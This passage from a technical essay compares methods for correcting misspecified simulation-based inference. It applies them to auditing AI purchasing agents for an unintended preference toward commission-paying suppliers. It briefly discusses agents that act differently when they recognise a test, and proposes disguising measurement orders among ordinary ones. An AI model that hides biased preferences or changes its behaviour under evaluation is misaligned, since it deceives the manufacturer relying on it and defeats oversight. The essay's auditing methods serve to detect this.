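2. For each case in the calibration set, run the simulator with the known parameters. Adjust a copy of the summary network until its summary of the real data matches the average summary of the simulated data.
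3. Summarise all the new real datasets with the adjusted copy, and a fresh set of simulations with the original network.
4. Match real to simulated summaries by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Each real dataset can be matched to several simulations.
5. For each real dataset, average the network's posteriors for the simulations matched to it.

Suppose every order has a gap of 1. An agent with w = 2 that chooses at random in 20% of its orders gives the commission-paying supplier 80.5% of them, while a simulated agent with the same weight gives it 88.1%. Step 2 would learn from agents like this to treat a real share of 80.5% like a simulated share of 88.1%, without anyone needing to know that random choices caused the difference. The network would then return a posterior near 2.

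Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two physical experiments. In one experiment, a camera photographs a coloured light through two polarisers, and the task is to infer the light's colour and how much the polarisers dim it. The simulator draws only a plain hexagon. The experimenters set the light themselves, so they knew the right answers. Across the six tasks, RoPE was the only method that consistently gave informative posteriors that were calibrated or slightly too wide, even with very small calibration sets. However, the uncorrected network did best on an epidemic task.

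RoPE assumes that the real data contain no information about the parameters beyond what the matching simulation contains. If the simulator left out the weight on quality, for example, RoPE couldn't recover it. The matching can also make the estimates worse when the prior is wrong. Strict matching uses every simulation equally, so the posteriors averaged over all real datasets reproduce the prior. For the fifty agents in the second example, the estimates would average 0, which is much worse than the uncorrected 2.4. A looser version can leave some simulations unmatched, so it is more robust to a wrong prior.

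RoPE needs the whole batch of real datasets at once, which is inconvenient when logs arrive one at a time. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) removes this requirement. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) also removes it, and its method, FMCPE, drops RoPE's assumption about what the real data contain. FMCPE trains two flows on the calibration set. The first turns a real dataset into a plausible simulated one, which is then fed to the original network. The second moves the network's draws towards the known parameters. Because the draws are usually close to correct already, the second flow has less to learn and needs fewer examples.

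Ruhlmann and colleagues used calibration sets of 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 cases on four tasks, including the light experiment, and tested on 2,000 other cases. FMCPE was generally more accurate than RoPE, a network trained on the calibration set alone, and a simulation-trained network fine-tuned on the calibration set. The fine-tuned network often returned posteriors that were too narrow and missed the true value, particularly with 10 or 50 calibration cases. RoPE's posteriors tended to be too wide, and in some comparisons they were so flat that the researchers left them out of the plots. On a simple Gaussian task, RoPE had the better calibration histograms with few calibration cases, but adding more cases didn't improve them.

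*MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) replaces known parameters with text, such as the instructions given to participants in an experiment. A network learns from the text how far to shift the data before they enter the original estimator. On a model of reaction times, this correction closed 101% of the gap between the uncorrected estimator and an ideal one, compared with 80% for RoPE. RoPE did better on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting. For a purchasing agent, the text could be the system prompt. But the basic version of MA-SBI trains on pairs of real and simulated data with the same inputs, and an analyst could rarely make such pairs without already knowing the parameters.

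### Real logs with unknown weights

Unsupervised domain adaptation needs real logs but not the true parameters behind them. During training, it penalises the summary network when its summaries of real and simulated logs differ. The penalty can be the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of summaries, or how well a classifier can tell them apart. The network therefore learns to leave out features that occur in only one kind of log. This helps if those features are noise, but if they are evidence of unusual parameters, the summaries lose that evidence.

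In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on a task in which a network reconstructs handwritten digits from blurred photographs. They changed either the photographs or the digits. The digits are the parameters, so replacing them with digits from another collection is a prior shift. The table shows some of the errors, including those of an alternative method that adds random noise to the training data.

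| Training method | Different digits (prior shift) | More blur | Noise in 10% of pixels | Two rows blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPE | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Noise added in training | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Classifier penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| MMD penalty, strength 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| MMD penalty, strength 1 | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

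Domain adaptation reduced the error when the photographs changed but increased it when the digits changed. With the strongest MMD penalty, the summaries became almost identical because they no longer contained any useful information.

Adaptation can also make a shift harder to detect. Under the prior shift, the classifier penalty cut the distance between real and simulated summaries from 0.249 to 0.016, while the error rose from 0.252 to 0.344. An analyst who monitored only that distance would think the shift had been corrected. Elsemüller and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether the adapted network's posteriors reproduce the real data better than the original network's do. In their experiments, this check detected the failures under prior shift.

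For the fifty agents with high commission weights, complete alignment would have the same effect as RoPE's strict matching, and the estimates would average about 0. The real summaries differ from the simulated ones because these agents give commissions more weight, and the training would remove that difference.

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, present RVNP, a method that explicitly models real data as simulated data plus an error. RVNP learns the size of the error from many real datasets while it trains the posterior network, then fine-tunes the network on simulations with that error added. They report better calibration on several benchmarks with faulty simulators, but state that finding the best-fitting error model of the chosen kind doesn't guarantee the right coverage.

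RVNP's results depend heavily on the choice of error model. The two that O'Callaghan and colleagues test add normal noise with a mean of zero, so they can spread the simulated data out but can't shift them. Random choices, however, pull every agent's share of orders towards 50%, which makes the shares less spread out. If the prior were right, RVNP would probably find that adding almost no noise fits best, and the error in w would remain. The analyst could use an error model that includes random choices, but would have to suspect already that they were the cause.

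### No extra information

A tempered posterior gives the data less influence. It is proportional to

prior × likelihood^κ,

where κ = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and κ close to 0 gives the prior. For a log of 1,000 orders, κ = 0.1 has the same effect as having only 100 orders with the same shares. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a single network that takes κ as an input, so the analyst can see the posterior for many values of κ almost instantly. On four benchmarks, its accuracy was competitive with that of MCMC methods that have to run again for each dataset and each κ. That comparison measures how well the network computes tempered posteriors, not whether they contain the true parameters.

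Take the agent with w = 2 and 20% random choices, 1,000 orders at a gap of 1, and a standard normal prior:

| κ | Approximate 95% interval for w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 to 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 to 2.1 |

At κ = 0.02 the interval includes the true weight, but it is so wide that the agent's preference for commissions could be slight or strong. At κ = 0.01 the manufacturer can't rule out that the agent ignores commissions. Tempering also moves the centre of the interval away from 2, because the prior is centred on 0. An analyst can't tell from the log which κ is right. They could choose the value that gives the correct coverage on a calibration set, but that set would also give them enough information to try RoPE or FMCPE.

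### Making agents with known weights

Calibration sets are rare in economics because nobody can give a shopper a known set of preferences. An analyst can do this with an AI agent, either by instructing it to accept a price 2% higher for each point of commission or by training it on a reward with that weight, and then collect a log of its orders.

However, the studies of prompted and fine-tuned models showed that the weights in a model's choices can differ considerably from the intended ones. If the analyst treated the intended weights as the truth, RoPE or FMCPE would learn to estimate the builder's intentions. Those estimates would be useless to a manufacturer trying to find out whether an agent does something its builder didn't intend.

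A coverage test that used the intended weights would also be misleading. Suppose the estimator is perfectly calibrated, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, and the agents' actual weights differ from the intended ones with a standard deviation of 1. Only about 62% of the 95% intervals would contain the intended weight, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the estimator was overconfident.

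A separate experiment is a better way to measure each agent's commission weight. The analyst offers the agent identical parts from two suppliers with a commission gap of 1, and varies how much more the commission-paying supplier charges. The premium at which the agent splits its orders evenly is the commission weight in percent of the price, called w_c in the six-parameter estimator. Neither random choices, which also split evenly, nor the noise scale affects this premium. The analyst has to alternate which supplier is listed first, because agents often favour the top of the list.

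With a noise scale of 2 and 20% random choices, 1,000 orders near the point of indifference would give an estimate of w_c with a standard error of about 0.16. Errors of this size would lower the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated estimator only from 95% to 94%.

The premium also includes the effect of any belief that suppliers who pay commissions are more reliable. A calibration set can therefore correct the estimated response to commissions, but it can't separate values from beliefs unless the experiment also varies the evidence about reliability.

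### A calibration set for the purchasing agent

A reasonable design would be:

1. Build 300 agents on the same base models as the deployed ones, some by prompting and some by fine-tuning, with intended values of w_c from −4 to 8.
2. Measure each agent's actual w_c with 1,000 orders.
3. Have each agent place another 100 orders, with menus and instructions copied from real logs. The estimator sees only these.
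4. Use 150 agents to train the correction, and keep the other 150 for testing.

This takes 330,000 calls, or about $330 at a tenth of a cent each, plus the cost of fine-tuning.

The coverage test counts how many of the 150 test agents have a measured weight outside their 95% interval. A calibrated estimator would miss seven or eight on average and 13 or more only about 4% of the time, so 13 misses is a sensible threshold for rejecting the estimator. If the true coverage were 90%, the test would detect this about 75% of the time. A much smaller test set would be nearly useless. With ten agents, an estimator with 73% coverage, as in the second example, would still cover nine or ten of them about 20% of the time.

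The result applies to deployed agents only if they resemble the agents built for calibration. Wehenkel and colleagues assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same process as the real cases. That assumption holds when an experimenter picks settings for a light at random. It is much less plausible for deployed agents, which may have a longer system prompt, a memory of past orders, or a preference for commissions that arose by accident in training and not from an instruction.

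The analyst can roughly gauge how much this matters by holding out whole groups of agents instead of random individuals. For example, they could train the correction on prompted agents and test it on fine-tuned ones, or leave out one base model at a time. If coverage fell from 95% to 70% on the group left out, the analyst should expect similar losses on deployed agents. They could also find some differences between built and deployed agents by comparing summaries of their logs, as in the tests for unusual logs.

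The best calibration cases would be a random sample of the deployed agents. If the software company allowed it, the manufacturer could measure the premium for, say, 50 of the 600 logs a year while the same model and prompt were still running, at a cost of about a dollar per log. At that price it could measure every agent it had access to, and would need the estimator mainly for logs from versions that no longer exist or from agents it can't experiment on. Those agents may differ from the ones it can measure, so the intervals for their logs would remain less certain.

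Even a measured weight can be wrong if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a thousand nearly identical offers in a row would be easy to recognise. The manufacturer could make the test harder to recognise by spreading the measurement offers among ordinary orders and keeping the premiums within the range that real suppliers charge.
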